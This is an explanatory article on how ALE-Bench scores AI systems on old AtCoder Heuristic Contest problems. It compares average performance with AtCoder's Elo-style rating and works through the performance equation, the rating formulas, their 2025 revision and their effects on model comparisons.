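# Average performance and Elo-style ratings as overall scores for AI systems on a fixed problem set

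## Fixed problem sets, contest rankings and Elo ratings

A benchmark is a set of tasks for comparing AI systems, and it usually gives each system one overall score. When the tasks come from old programming contests, one can rank a system's answer to each problem against the original contestants' answers and convert that rank into a rating. The method of combining these ratings into an overall score can change how the systems compare.

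*ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) gave four language models the same 40 optimization problems, with up to four hours for each. Two of the models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 mini, had almost the same average performance, 1220 and 1217, but their ratings were 1891 and 1636. The averages place both models near the middle of the human field (top 51.1% and top 51.5%), while the ratings place DeepSeek-R1 in the top 18.3% and GPT-4.1 mini in the top 30.5%.

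Each model's average and rating come from the same 40 results, so the 255-point gap must come from how the two scores are calculated. The aim here is to explain how the gap arises and which score to trust for which question. The two models are now old. In December 2025, an agent entered by the Japanese company Sakana AI finished ahead of all 804 human contestants in a live contest of the same series. The agent is a program that calls language models thousands of times to write and test solutions. Comparing stronger systems still requires an overall score, so the choice between an average and a rating remains.

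### A problem with no known best answer

The contests are the AtCoder Heuristic Contests (AHC), which the Japanese company AtCoder has run since March 2021. For each contest, AtCoder chooses a single problem whose best solution is hard to find. Contestants compete to get as close to that solution as they can, whereas in an ordinary programming contest a solution is either right or wrong.

The sixth contest, ahc006, for example, set a task called "Food Delivery" (AtCoder, 2021). Contestants had four hours on 14 November, and each program had two seconds of computing time per test case. A courier starts from an office in the middle of a square map, 800 units on a side. Each of the 1,000 orders has a restaurant and a customer at random points. The program has to choose exactly 50 orders and plan the shortest route it can that begins and ends at the office and visits each chosen restaurant before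 its customer. The courier can carry any number of meals at once but moves only horizontally and vertically.

Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* puts the number of possible combinations at roughly 10^200. No program could ever check them all, and nobody knows the shortest route. Contestants use search methods instead. A common one is simulated annealing, which repeatedly makes small changes to a solution and accepts some bad ones early on to avoid getting stuck.

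The scoring rule for ahc006 awards 10^8 / (1000 + T) points, rounded, for a route of total length T, and adds up the points over 100 test cases. A route of length 4,000 earns 20,000 points and one of length 5,000 earns 16,667. You can't judge a total of 1.67 million on its own, because it depends on two constants that the problem's author picked and on how short a route the map allows.

Other AHC problems use rules of a different form. In ahc017, each test case contributes the lowest score among all participants divided by the contestant's own score. In ahc025, it contributes the contestant's rank on that case. An average of raw scores across such problems would mostly depend on the problem with the largest scores.

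Ranks avoid this problem. Fiftieth place out of a thousand means much the same on a delivery problem as on a scheduling problem. But ranks discard margins, so a route 1% shorter than the next contestant's and a route 20% shorter can both be worth one place. A rank also depends on who competed, so converting it into a comparable number has to account for the strength of the field.

### How ALE-Bench uses the old contests

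ALE-Bench is a joint project of Sakana AI and AtCoder. By May 2025 AtCoder had held 49 rated heuristic contests, and Imajuku and colleagues took the 40 problems that AtCoder had created. Of these, 23 come from short contests, most of them four hours long, and 17 from long contests of eight to fifteen days. The subjects include routing, planning, puzzles and the control of several agents at once. One of the authors, who helps run the contests, also picked a "lite" set of 10 problems, five short and five long, for cheaper comparisons. These problems are fairly hard, so scores on the two sets aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's o4-mini-high averaged 1520 on the full set and 1411 on the lite set with the same programs.

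Each problem comes with its statement, a scoring program, a tool for drawing solutions, and the human leaderboard from the original contest. An AI system reads the statement, writes a program, tries it on public test cases, and can revise it any number of times until the time runs out. It then submits a single final program. The benchmark runs that program on the private test cases and finds where its total score would have placed on the human leaderboard. On problems with relative scoring, like ahc017, the software first recomputes every human contestant's score with the AI system included. The resulting rank determines the system's *performance* on the problem, which is usually between 0 and 3500.

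In ahc006, as in other short contests, human contestants could submit repeatedly and keep their highest score. Gemini 2.5 Pro had only one submission, which put it at a disadvantage. It sometimes wrote programs that used 1.98 of the permitted 2 seconds, and when a few test cases ran over the limit, it scored zero on the whole problem under the benchmark's rules.

Other conditions also differed from the contests. The models had only four hours, even on problems where people had been given one or two weeks, and they could not see other contestants' scores, which people sometimes use to guess at a good approach. But o4-mini-high generated more than 100 programs in its four hours, while Sakana AI estimates that a person might refine the code a dozen times at most. Each model went through the set only once, so a three-point difference between two averages is best treated as no difference.

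### Ratings and performances

The rating scale goes back to chess. The physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised a system in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. In its usual modern form, if player A has rating a and player B has rating b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a) / 400))

The Elo formula predicts the result of a game from only the difference between the two players' ratings. Players with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning, a 200-point lead gives the stronger player about a 76% chance, and a 400-point lead makes the odds ten to one in that player's favor. After each game, a player who did better than predicted gains points, and one who did worse loses points. Over many games, the ratings settle near values that fit the results. They are meaningful only within the pool of players whose games produced them.

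The two models from the beginning provide a test of this. DeepSeek-R1's rating is 255 points higher, and 10^(−255/400) is about 0.23, so the formula gives it a winning chance of 1/1.23, or 81%. If these were chess ratings, DeepSeek-R1 should have done better than GPT-4.1 mini on 32 or 33 of the 40 problems. Imajuku and colleagues' problem-by-problem results show DeepSeek-R1 ahead on 16 problems, GPT-4.1 mini ahead on 21, and the two level on three.

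So the model with the much higher rating lost the head-to-head. The three-point gap between the averages would have implied a winning chance of 50.4%, which is at least close to the actual result. AtCoder's heuristic rating looks like an Elo rating and is calculated from values produced by an Elo-like method, but here it doesn't predict head-to-head results, as an Elo rating is supposed to.

A performance scores a single contest result. It is roughly the rating of someone who would normally finish in that place against that field, whereas a rating summarizes a contestant's whole record. Sakana AI's agent came 154th in its first live contest, AHC046, for a performance of 1915. In a benchmark run on ahc039, it wrote a program that would have placed fifth in the original contest, for a performance of 2880. The agent won a contest in December 2025, but the rating Sakana AI then calculated from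 its whole record was 2592, which would put it 66th among active contestants.

Performance and rating are easy to confuse because AtCoder reports them on what looks like one scale, with the same colours for both. A score from 2000 to 2399 is yellow whether it describes one contest or several years of them. But a person's average performance can be well below their rating. In the AtCoder statistics that Imajuku and colleagues report, people with ratings from 2000 to 2100 had an average performance of 1643.

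### What a human record has that a benchmark run lacks

People choose which contests to enter. The same statistics cover everyone who had entered at least five contests. Of the 49 contests held by then, people rated 1200 to 1300 had entered an average of 11, and those rated 2000 to 2100 an average of 24. Keener contestants are probably also better, but part of the pattern comes from the rating itself, which can be well below a person's real skill until they have entered several contests.

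Ranking people is harder when they can choose whether to compete. If AtCoder ranked contestants by their average performance, they could protect a good average by avoiding unfamiliar problems, or by submitting nothing when a contest was going badly. Beginners would risk a low average just by entering. When AtCoder launched the series, it announced a rating that would not fall after a poor result, and the Japanese version of the announcement said the rating would reward a contestant's best performances over a good average. Imajuku and colleagues add that AtCoder wants contestants to try risky strategies that might do very well, and that people are more willing to take risks when a failure doesn't lower their rating.

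Human ratings can also depend on when the contests took place. Under the formula that AtCoder's *AHC's New Rating System* introduced in 2025, each performance counts for less as days pass after the contest, so two people with identical performances can now have different ratings if one of them competed three years earlier. The formula also gives the short contests of 2025 half the weight of long ones, because AtCoder planned twelve short contests and only six long ones that year and did not want the short ones to dominate the ratings.

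The human contestants and the tools they use also change over time. AtCoder's *Introduction of Generative AI Rules in AHC* noted that contestants were increasingly using AI, and restricted the automatic generation of large numbers of candidate programs. AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* set stricter rules for short contests from 29 August 2026, as part of a plan to prohibit generative AI there except for code completion. The leaderboards in ALE-Bench stop in April 2025, so a system scored on them today is compared with the contestants of those years, whatever tools they used. A performance of 2000 in a live contest in late 2026 is measured against a different group of contestants.

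A benchmarked system must attempt every problem on the list, including the kinds it is bad at. Its rating needs no incentives for entering or gambling. In the 2025 tests, each model worked through four years of contests in about two days, so there are no old results to discount in favour of recent ones.

For these reasons, Imajuku and colleagues strongly recommend average performance for AI systems and keep the rating mainly for comparison with people. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, has followed them. The chart on its *ALE-Bench* page shows average performance by default, with contest rank as the alternative.

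## How a rank on one problem becomes a performance value

ALE-Bench turns a program's test-case scores into a performance value in three steps. It combines the scores into a total, finds where that total would have placed among the human contestants, and converts the place into a value on AtCoder's scale. The last step has the largest effect on the overall scores, because moving up one place adds about one point in the middle of the table but can add hundreds when going from second to first.

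### From test cases to a rank

On most problems, the total is the sum of the scores on the individual test cases. *AgentDiscover* (2026) describes a system in which coding agents build on a shared database of earlier attempts. The system's three runs on the food-delivery problem, ahc006, scored 2,324,852, 2,323,655 and 2,309,017 over the 100 test cases. The best run averaged about 23,249 points per case, which corresponds to a route of roughly 3,300 units. We can rank such a total just by counting the humans who scored higher.

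Short contests typically have hundreds of final test cases and long ones have thousands. The lite version of ALE-Bench keeps only the first 10% of the cases for long contests, and Imajuku and colleagues rebuilt the human leaderboards from those cases. The same program can therefore rank differently on the same problem in the lite and full versions.

Some problems need an extra step because AtCoder compares contestants on each test case before adding up the results. In ahc017, it divides the lowest score on the case by the contestant's own score. In ahc025, it ranks the contestants on each case. In ahc016, where higher scores are better, it divides the contestant's score by the highest score anyone achieved on the case.

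These methods stop a few large test cases from deciding the contest. They also make everyone's total depend on who else took part. Here is a made-up contest with two test cases, scored as in ahc017, in which an AI system joins two human contestants:

| Contestant | Cost, case 1 | Cost, case 2 | Total without the AI system | Total with the AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 12,000 | 1.83 | 1.23 |
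| B | 150 | 10,000 | 1.67 | 1.27 |
| AI system | 40 | 20,000 | – | 1.50 |

Without the AI system, A beats B. Adding the system lowers the minimum cost on the first case to 40, which cuts A's score there from 1 to 0.4 and B's from 0.67 to 0.27. A loses more than B, so B moves ahead even though neither one's costs have changed. The system ranks first despite having the highest combined cost of the three.

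This is why ALE-Bench recalculates the human scores on these problems. It does this separately for each AI system, comparing that system only with the humans, so two systems' ranks on such a problem come from slightly different standings.

Scoring by rank on each case also hides how much better one program is than another. *AgentDiscover* lists five systems' results on AHC025, where a lower raw total is better:

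| System | Raw total | Relative score (billions) | Place among original contestants |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 95,926,386 | 92.6 | 37th |
| EvoX | 39,086,466 | 94.5 | 21st |
| ShinkaEvolve | 31,925,711 | 95.9 | 12th |
| CORAL | 25,923,844 | 98.5 | 2nd |
| AgentDiscover | 19,173,103 | 98.8 | 1st |

AgentDiscover's raw total is 26% lower than CORAL's, but its relative score is only 0.3% higher, a difference of one place in the ranking. The relative scores also change as other people submit programs after the contest, while the raw totals stay fixed.

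### AtCoder's performance equation

AtCoder converts a rank into a performance by asking how strong a contestant would have to be to expect that rank. Each person in the field has an *internal rating*, an estimate of their strength from earlier contests. If a_i is the internal rating of contestant i, and r is the rank to convert, the performance is the value of X that satisfies

Σ 1 / (1 + 6^((X − a_i) / 400)) = r − 0.5

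Two independent sources give this equation. One is Acgo, a Chinese contest site that modelled its ratings on version 1.00 of AtCoder's rating document, which Imajuku and colleagues also cite for their performance values. The other is keymoon's *ac-predictor-en*, a browser script that predicts performances during AtCoder contests.

Each term on the left is the chance that contestant i finishes ahead of someone with strength X. The sum of the terms is the expected number of contestants who finish ahead of that person. A higher X makes every term smaller, so only one value of X can fit a given rank. There is usually no neat formula for X, so the script starts with the range from −2048 to 6144 and halves it 14 times, each time keeping the half that contains the answer.

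A contestant in rank r has r − 1 people ahead, but the total is r − 0.5 because the sum runs over all rated contestants, including the one in question. Someone who performs exactly at their internal rating contributes 1/2 for "beating" themselves. The extra 1/2 also keeps the winner's performance value finite, since without it the winner's terms would have to add up to zero, and no finite X can do that.

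AtCoder's equation has a 6 where the usual Elo formula has a 10. A 400-point lead therefore means odds of six to one, and a 200-point lead gives a 71% chance of winning instead of 76%. (Codeforces, another contest platform, uses a similar equation with base 10, and *CodeElo* (2025) adapts it for language models.) Even with AtCoder's constant, the rating gap between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 mini predicts about 30 wins for DeepSeek-R1, far more than the actual 16.

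### A field of 1,000 equals

Suppose 1,000 people enter a contest and all have an internal rating of 1200. All the terms in the sum are then the same, and the equation has an exact solution:

X = 1200 + 400 × log₆((1000 − (r − 0.5)) / (r − 0.5))

For first place, the fraction is 999.5 / 0.5 = 1999. Its logarithm to base 6 is about 4.242, so the winner's performance is 1200 + 1697, or 2897. The same calculation for other places gives:

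| Place | Performance | Points lost by dropping one place |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2897 | 245 |
| 2nd | 2651 | 114 |
| 3rd | 2537 | 75 |
| 10th | 2237 | 23 |
| 21st | 2063 | 11 |
| 100th | 1692 | 2.5 |
| 500th | 1200 | 0.9 |
| 999th | −251 | 245 |
| 1,000th | −497 | – |

Because the formula uses a logarithm, one place matters more near the top of the ranking than in the middle. Dropping from first to second raises r − 0.5 from 0.5 to 1.5, a factor of three, and lowers the performance value by about 245 points. Dropping from 500th to 501st raises r − 0.5 from 499.5 to 500.5, a change of only 0.2%. The scale is symmetrical, so places near the bottom are also far apart.

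If the AHC025 contestants had formed a field like this one, AgentDiscover's one-place lead over CORAL would have been worth 245 points. The 16 places between OpenEvolve and EvoX would have been worth only 132, although EvoX's raw total was 59% lower. A performance value measures how unusual a result was among the entrants, which can differ greatly from how much better the solution was.

In real contests, too, performance rises steeply near the top of the ranking. In AtCoder Grand Contest 032, an ordinary programming contest with a strong field, AtCoder gave second place a performance of 4165, twelfth place 3575 and 107th place 2597, according to its records for those three contestants. Performance fell by an average of 59 points per place between second and twelfth, and by about 10 per place between twelfth and 107th.

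### How the field changes the value

Adding 100 points to everyone's internal rating adds exactly 100 points to every performance, because the equation contains only differences. The number of entrants matters less. In a field of equals rated 1200, first place gives a performance of 2897 with 1,000 contestants and 3052 with 2,000. With 805 contestants, as in AHC058, where Sakana AI's agent beat 804 humans, it would give 2848.

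Real fields also mix strong and weak contestants, which makes top places worth more. Suppose half of the 1,000 contestants have an internal rating of 800 and half have 1600. The average is still 1200, and so is the value of a middle place, but first place rises from 2897 to 3148. Nearly all of that value comes from the stronger half, since first place would still be worth 3142 without the 500 weaker contestants.

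The next table compares some real AHC results with the values for 1,000 equal contestants. The two AHC036 results come from CLIST's *Standings RECRUIT Nihonbashi Half Marathon 2024 Summer(AtCoder Heuristic Contest 036)*, and the AHC003 and AHC004 results belong to one contestant whose record appears on competitiveprogramming.info. The other two are the Sakana AI agent's results mentioned earlier.

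| Place and contest | Actual performance | Value among 1,000 equals |
|---|---|---|
| 5th, AHC039 | 2880 | 2405 |
| 22nd, AHC036 | 2516 | 2052 |
| 154th, AHC046 | 1915 | 1581 |
| 473rd, AHC036 | 1310 | 1225 |
| 604th, AHC004 | 180 | 1106 |
| 824th, AHC003 | 642 | 856 |

The comparison is rough because the contests had different numbers of entrants, but high places are worth 300 to 500 points more than they would be among equals, and low places are worth less. Sakana AI's agent came 21st among more than 1,000 people in AHC047. The simple example gives 2063 for that rank, but the real value was probably several hundred points higher.

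The last two rows show why a rank means little on its own. The contestant finished 220 places higher in AHC004 than in AHC003 but received a much lower performance value. AHC004 probably had fewer entrants, which would put 604th place close to the bottom.

A single strong entrant can also raise the values at the top. Replacing one of the 1,000 equally rated entrants with one rated 2800 raises the value for first place from 2897 to 3049, for second from 2651 to 2754, and for 21st from 2063 to 2074. Values in the middle change by less than a point. These changes occur even if the strong entrant wins, because the sum includes the winner's own internal rating.

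#### Internal ratings and newcomers

According to Acgo, an internal rating is a weighted average of a person's past performances, in which each performance counts 10% less than the one after it. Someone whose last three performances were 1500, 1200 and 900, from newest to oldest, would have an internal rating of 1221. The internal rating differs from the public rating, and it goes down after a bad contest.

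First-time contestants have no past performances, so AtCoder gives them a provisional value. In keymoon's script, this value is 1000 for heuristic contests. The script may be out of date, because it uses 800, 1000 or 1200 for ordinary contests, depending on the type, whereas AtCoder has said it used 800 for all new users.

AtCoder's *Updating the Internal Rating for First-Time Participants* announced that this rating would increase from 800 to 1200, starting with the 430th AtCoder Beginner Contest. AtCoder believed that newcomers had become stronger in the six years since it last changed the value. The change also affects everyone else's performance values. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 contestants are newcomers and the other 700 have internal ratings of 1200. Counting the newcomers as 1200 instead of 800 raises the performance value for a middle place from 1089 to 1200, but for first place only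 from 2832 to 2897.

AtCoder's own simulation showed the same pattern. Two years after the change, regular contestants at the level of the Beginner Contests might gain about 200 points, while those above 2800 would gain at most about 30. The effect can build up because higher performances raise the internal ratings used in the next contest's equation.

None of this means that anyone's programs have improved. ALE-Bench uses the performance values that people received at the time, so the values for each of its 40 problems reflect that contest's provisional values and entrants.

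#### Performance caps

Some contests also cap performance. According to keymoon's script, AtCoder's cap is 400 points above the upper limit of the rating range for which a contest counts, and there is no cap when the contest counts for everyone. AtCoder's records for two contestants fit this rule. One got exactly 3200 for fifth place in AtCoder Regular Contest 102, which fits a limit of 2800, and 3852 for fifth place in Grand Contest 033. The other got exactly 1600 for 31st place in a Beginner Contest, which fits a limit of 1200.

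Other sites set tighter limits. Acgo caps performances at 100 points above the rating limit, and solved.ac's *Arena Rating System* caps them at values from 1800 to 3400, depending on the class of the contest. A cap reduces how much one excellent result can add to an overall score. The AHC counts for contestants at every level, so its performances have no such cap.

### ALE-Bench's shortcut

ALE-Bench takes the AI system's rank and looks up the performance of the human who held that rank in the contest. A program that would have come 21st gets the performance of the person who came 21st. ALE-Bench does not solve the equation again for each AI system, which would require internal ratings for everyone in the contest and for the system itself.

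For most places the lookup should be very close to the full calculation, since one extra contestant hardly changes a field of hundreds. The extra contestant can matter more at the very top, as the example with the 2800-rated entrant shows. The lookup also sets a ceiling on each problem, because a system that beats every human gets the human winner's performance, whether it wins narrowly or by 26%. Two systems that both beat the winner get the same value, even if their raw scores differ.

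AtCoder's method gives tied contestants the average of the places they occupy. If four people tie for third to sixth place, the equation uses a rank of 4.5 for all of them. The leaderboard lists all four as third and the next contestant as seventh. An AI system could still end up fifth on a problem like ahc017, where recalculating the scores might separate people who had tied.

ALE-Bench fills such gaps by drawing a straight line between the neighboring ranks. In the field of 1,000 equal contestants, the four tied contestants would each have a performance of 2432, and seventh place would have 2323. Fifth place is halfway between third and seventh, so the system would get about 2377. The equation gives 2405 for an untied fifth place, which is 28 points higher. An error of that size on one problem changes an average over 40 problems by less than one point.

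Low values are a bigger departure from AtCoder's practice. Epoch AI describes the performance scale as running from roughly 0 to 3500, but the equation itself has no lower limit, and last place among the 1,000 equals is worth −497. AtCoder adjusts values below 400 so that contestants never see a negative number. In the formula that both Acgo and keymoon give, a value x below 400 becomes

400 × e^((x − 400) / 400)

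This turns 0 into 147 and −497 into 43. It also compresses the bottom of the scale, so the 245 points between the last two places in the example shrink to 36.

ALE-Bench applies this adjustment when it calculates a rating, but not when it calculates a performance. An AI system near the bottom of the table can therefore have a negative performance, which lowers its average more than AtCoder's adjusted value would. The contestant who came 604th in AHC004 had a published performance of 180. If that is an adjusted value, the original was about 81, which is what an AI system in the same place would get.

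### A logarithmic measure of rank

AtCoder's equation is one of several ways to turn a rank into a number. Batty (2026), in *An Elo-based Rating System for Topcoder Single Round Matches*, proposed a simpler one for the contests that the company Topcoder ran from 2001 to 2024. It treats a contest as if it were a knockout tournament and asks how many matches each contestant would have won. With n contestants, the number for rank r is

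log₂ n − log₂ r

In a knockout tournament of 1,024 players, the winner has ten wins and the runner-up nine. Halving the rank number always adds one win, so with 1,000 contestants, first place counts as 9.97 wins, second as 8.97, 21st as 5.57, 500th as exactly 1, and last as 0.

The two measures behave alike near the top, where both depend on the logarithm of the rank, and differ most at the bottom. Falling from 500th to last lowers Batty's measure by one win, the same as falling from first to second. In AtCoder's equation, the same fall from 500th to last lowers the performance value by almost 1,700 points, about seven times as much as falling from first to second. A very bad result would therefore lower a system's score much less on a benchmark that used Batty's measure than on one that used AtCoder's equation.

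The number of wins does not reflect how strong the contestants are, so Batty compares it with an expected number. The Elo formula gives each contestant an expected rank, and the contestant's net performance is log₂(expected rank) − log₂(actual rank). Someone who was expected to come 40th and came 10th is two wins above expectations. The rating then changes in proportion to net performance. This works for people with a history of contests, but an AI system that is new to a benchmark has no rating to calculate an expected rank from. AtCoder's equation can give it a performance value without a prior rating.

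Batty's work also gives a reason to be cautious about the top places. A contestant can drop from first to second because one opponent had an unusually good day, but dropping from 1,000th to 2,000th means falling behind another 1,000 people, which is much less likely to be luck. Although both drops count as one fewer win, the first is much weaker evidence of the contestant's skill. Batty's rating system therefore changes ratings less when a result depends on only a few opponents.

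It also reduces the effect of extreme results. In an early version, a person who was expected to come 500th but won the contest would be almost nine wins above expectations, and the system would count this as about 4.3 wins. AtCoder's performance equation has no such reduction.

Batty chose these adjustments because they improved predictions across 817,969 individual results. The early version predicted ranks better than Topcoder's ratings did in 86.5% of 2,182 rounds. The gain was modest, since its predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.7, compared with 1.8 for Topcoder's ratings. Batty tuned and tested the system on the same contests, and did not compare it with AtCoder's equation. The results support treating extreme ranks with caution, but they don't show which formula would be best for a benchmark.

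In ALE-Bench, the human results never change, so every AI system competes against the same scores, including whatever luck affected them. This makes comparisons between systems fairer, but performance values still rise steeply between the top ranks. If the winner of an old contest beat the runner-up by a tiny margin, two AI systems with almost equal scores can place on either side of the winner and differ by hundreds of performance points on that problem.

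## How AtCoder's heuristic rating combines performances

AtCoder's heuristic rating is a weighted average in which a contestant's best results count most. Each contest a person enters adds their performance to the average, along with a series of lower values that hold down the ratings of people who have entered few contests. AtCoder revised the formula in 2025, but the rating is easiest to understand from the original version.

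### The original formula

*AHC rating calculation* (siman-man, 2023) gives the whole original formula in a short program. *AtCoderDetailedRating*, a browser script by merom686 that displays ratings to three decimal places, contains the same steps and constants.

The calculation first turns each performance p into 100 values:

p − S ln(j), for j = 1, 2, …, 100, where S = 724.4744

The natural logarithm of 1 is zero, so the first value is p itself. The second is 502 points below p, the third 796 below and the hundredth 3,336 below. A performance of 2000 produces the values 2000, 1498, 1204, 996 and so on.

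The values from all of a person's contests then go into a single list, sorted from highest to lowest. Only the top 100 count. If q₁ is the highest value, q₂ the next and so on, then

rating = (R q₁ + R² q₂ + … + R¹⁰⁰ q₁₀₀) / (R + R² + … + R¹⁰⁰), where R = 0.8272

Each value has about 83% of the weight of the one above it. The highest value has 17.3% of the total weight, the second 14.3% and the third 11.8%. The top five together have 61% and the top ten 85%, which leaves 15% for the other 90.

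The last step applies only if the result is below 400. It uses the same compression that AtCoder applies to low performances, so that nobody has a negative rating. Someone with a performance of 1200 in their first contest has a rating of 200 before this step and 243 after it.

The contestant who came 824th in AHC003 and 604th in AHC004 provides a real example. These are that person's results in the first four AtCoder Heuristic Contests, as competitiveprogramming.info lists them:

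| Contest | Performance | Rating afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AHC001 | 1527 | 527 |
| AHC002 | 1271 | 784 |
| AHC003 | 642 | 819 |
| AHC004 | 180 | 820 |

After the first contest, the sorted list began 1527, 1025, 731, 523. The second contest added 1271, 769, 475 and 97 lower values, so the list then began 1527, 1271, 1025, 769, 731. The formula reproduces the first three ratings to the nearest point and overestimates the fourth by one to three points, depending on whether the published 180 is already a compressed value.

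R is the tenth root of 0.15, which gives the top ten values exactly 85% of the weight. S makes a person's rating after one contest exactly 1000 points lower than their performance, before any compression.

### The effect of the number of contests

Suppose someone gets the same performance p in every contest. Their average performance is p from the start, but their rating takes a while to catch up:

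| Number of contests | Rating |
|---|---|
| 1 | p − 1000 |
| 2 | p − 632 |
| 3 | p − 448 |
| 5 | p − 256 |
| 10 | p − 83 |
| 20 | p − 11 |
| 40 | p, to the nearest point |

The lower values act as stand-ins for contests the person has not entered yet. After one contest, they fill 99 of the 100 places. After ten, the ten real performances fill the top ten places, and the stand-ins get 15% of the weight. After 40, the stand-ins get 0.05%.

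According to Imajuku and colleagues, AtCoder recommends at least five contests for an accurate rating. But after five equal results, the rating is still 256 points too low.

Real results vary, and a long record then has the opposite effect. Suppose a contestant gets 2000 in half of their contests and 1000 in the other half, for an average of 1500:

| Number of contests | Average performance | Rating |
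|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1500 | 1747 |
| 24 | 1500 | 1945 |
| 40 | 1500 | 1989 |

With 40 contests, the twenty good results fill the top 20 places, which have almost 98% of the weight. Most of the remaining weight goes to the good results' stand-ins. The twenty performances of 1000 rank so low that replacing them all with zeros would change the rating by less than a point.

The number of problems matters for AI systems too. Imajuku and colleagues reported scores for the same three models on both versions of ALE-Bench, using the same programs:

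| Model | Average, 10 problems | Rating, 10 problems | Average, 40 problems | Rating, 40 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1016 | 990 | 1217 | 1636 |
| o4-mini-high | 1411 | 1386 | 1520 | 2104 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1198 | 1195 | 1352 | 1960 |

On the lite set, each model's rating is slightly below its average. On the full set, the ratings are 400 to 600 points above the averages. The averages are 109 to 201 points lower on the lite set than on the full set, partly because the lite problems are harder, but the ratings are 646 to 765 points lower.

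Most of this extra difference comes from the models' best results. None of the three models reached a performance of 2000 on any of the ten lite problems. On the full set, GPT-4.1 mini did so once, Gemini 2.5 Pro three times and o4-mini-high six times. With 40 results, the weaker ones have little effect on the rating, whereas with ten, nearly all of them count.

A rating from the lite set is therefore a poor guide to what the same system would get on the full set. Comparisons with people have a similar problem, because a benchmarked system has 40 chances at a high result, while people rated 2000 to 2100 had entered an average of 24 contests. For the example contestant who alternates between good and bad results, going from 24 contests to 40 adds 44 points without any change in ability.

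### Why AtCoder rewards the best results

Under the original formula, entering a contest can never lower a contestant's rating. A new contest adds 100 values to the list and removes none, so the value at each rank can only stay the same or rise. The contestant in the earlier example came near the bottom in AHC004 and still gained a point.

In its Codeforces announcement of AHC025, AtCoder wrote that the heuristic rating "values the best performance rather than the average performance." It described this as a deliberate difference from its other ratings and invited people to join freely.

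The formula encourages people to enter contests and to take risks, as AtCoder intended. AtCoder's ordinary programming contests, which it calls algorithm contests, use a different formula. According to merom686's script, the rating for those contests is

800 × log₂(Σ 0.9^k 2^(p_k / 800) / Σ 0.9^k) − f(n)

Here p₁ is the most recent performance, p₂ the one before it and so on, and n is the number of contests. Each performance counts 10% less than the next more recent one. The powers of 2 give high performances some extra influence, since a performance 800 points higher contributes twice as much to the sum. The deduction f(n) lowers the ratings of contestants who have entered few contests, as the stand-ins do in the heuristic rating. It is 1200 points after one contest, 157 after ten and 5 after 40.

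The algorithm rating can fall. In AtCoder's *blueberry1001's Competition History*, a performance of 1255 on 6 April 2025 lowered the contestant's algorithm rating from 1862 to 1814, and a performance of 1705 six days later lowered it to 1803. The algorithm rating formula gives both new ratings for a contestant with a long record. Neither result could have lowered a heuristic rating under the original heuristic formula.

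To see how the two ratings treat risk, suppose a contestant has ten performances of 1600. In the next contest, they can use a safe method that will give them 1600 again, or a risky one that is equally likely to give them 2000 or 1200. Both methods have an expected performance of 1600.

| | Heuristic rating | Algorithm rating |
|---|---|---|
| Before the contest | 1517 | 1443 |
| After a safe 1600 | 1533 | 1463 |
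| After a successful gamble (2000) | 1614 | 1531 |
| After a failed gamble (1200) | 1521 | 1413 |

On the heuristic scale, the gamble gives an average rating of about 1568, 35 points more than the safe choice. If it fails, the contestant still gains 4 points, 12 fewer than the safe choice would have given. On the algorithm scale, the gamble is ahead by only 9 points on average, and the contestant loses 30 points if it fails.

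The heuristic rating's tolerance of failure makes sense for people. When someone finds a much better method for a delivery problem, a bad week the month before doesn't make that method less valuable.

The person running a benchmark, though, usually wants to know how a system will do on the next problem, so discarding most of the bad results loses useful evidence. Imajuku and colleagues also warn that one very high result can inflate the rating.

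AtCoder's algorithm rating would not solve the problem, because it depends on the order of the results. The contestant with twenty performances of 2000 and twenty of 1000 would have an algorithm rating of about 1920 if the good results came last, and about 1155 if they came first. A person's recent results may well be a better guide to their current ability, but an AI system's results on a fixed problem set have no natural order, so whoever runs the benchmark would have to invent one.

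### The 2025 revision

The original heuristic rating ignored the order and dates of performances, so one from 2021 counted as much as an equal one from 2024. AtCoder came to see this as a problem. It explained in its *AHC Survey* (2024) that contestants had become stronger since the series began, but performance values had risen less than it had expected. The same performance had become harder to earn, so old results had too much influence on ratings.

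AtCoder proposed lowering the value of each performance as time passed. To avoid pushing everyone's ratings down, it would also raise the value of recent performances, so that someone who kept getting similar results would keep about the same rating. In the survey, AtCoder asked contestants whether old performances should lose a year's worth of value every January or a little at each contest, based on the number of days since the previous one.

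The formula that AtCoder introduced in January 2025 reduces the value of each result as days pass after the contest, so a person's rating can now fall. AtCoder deliberately made this decline independent of whether the person competes, which means that entering another contest can only help their rating. In algorithm contests, by contrast, entering can lower a person's rating, because old results lose weight only when they enter another contest.

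If every performance loses value at the same rate, the rating of someone who stops competing falls at exactly that rate, as long as it stays above 400, because the weights in the formula add up to one. If performances lost 100 points a year, for example, a retired contestant rated 2000 would be rated 1900 a year later.

AtCoder recalculated everyone's rating under the new formula before AHC041, the first contest of 2025, and left the historical results unchanged. Some ratings could rise because the adjustment favored people whose good results were recent.

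The revision also gave each contest a weight. All contests through 2024 have a weight of 1, because AtCoder had held about as many short contests as long ones. In 2025, long contests still have a weight of 1, but short ones have 0.5. AtCoder defines the weights so that two performances of p in short contests contribute as much as one in a long contest. Leaving time decay aside, someone who entered only the short contests of 2025 would need two performances of p to reach a rating of p − 1000, and twenty to reach p − 83.

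One way to get this result is to let each value from a short contest take up half a place in the sorted list. A value at the top would then have 9.0% of the weight instead of 17.3%, and an identical value just below it would have 8.2%. Together they would have 17.3%, the same as a single value from a long contest.

AtCoder still gave the ratio as 0.5 to 1 in the summer of 2026. AtCoder's *Survey on Participation Divisions for Long-Term AHCs* (2026) proposed a larger change, which would split the long contests into one division for people working without generative AI and another for people who use it. Participants in both would solve the same problem and appear in the same standings, but each division would have its own rating. Neither would admit specialized systems such as Sakana AI's agent. If AtCoder goes ahead, anyone comparing an AI system's rating with human ratings will have to specify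 which division the human ratings come from.

#### Contest dates for an AI system

ALE-Bench calculates its ratings with the revised formula, which requires a date for every result. An agent that enters live contests has real dates for its results, so Sakana AI could calculate its agent's rating of 2592 in much the same way as a person's. But a language model that attempts 40 old problems in two days has no contest dates of its own.

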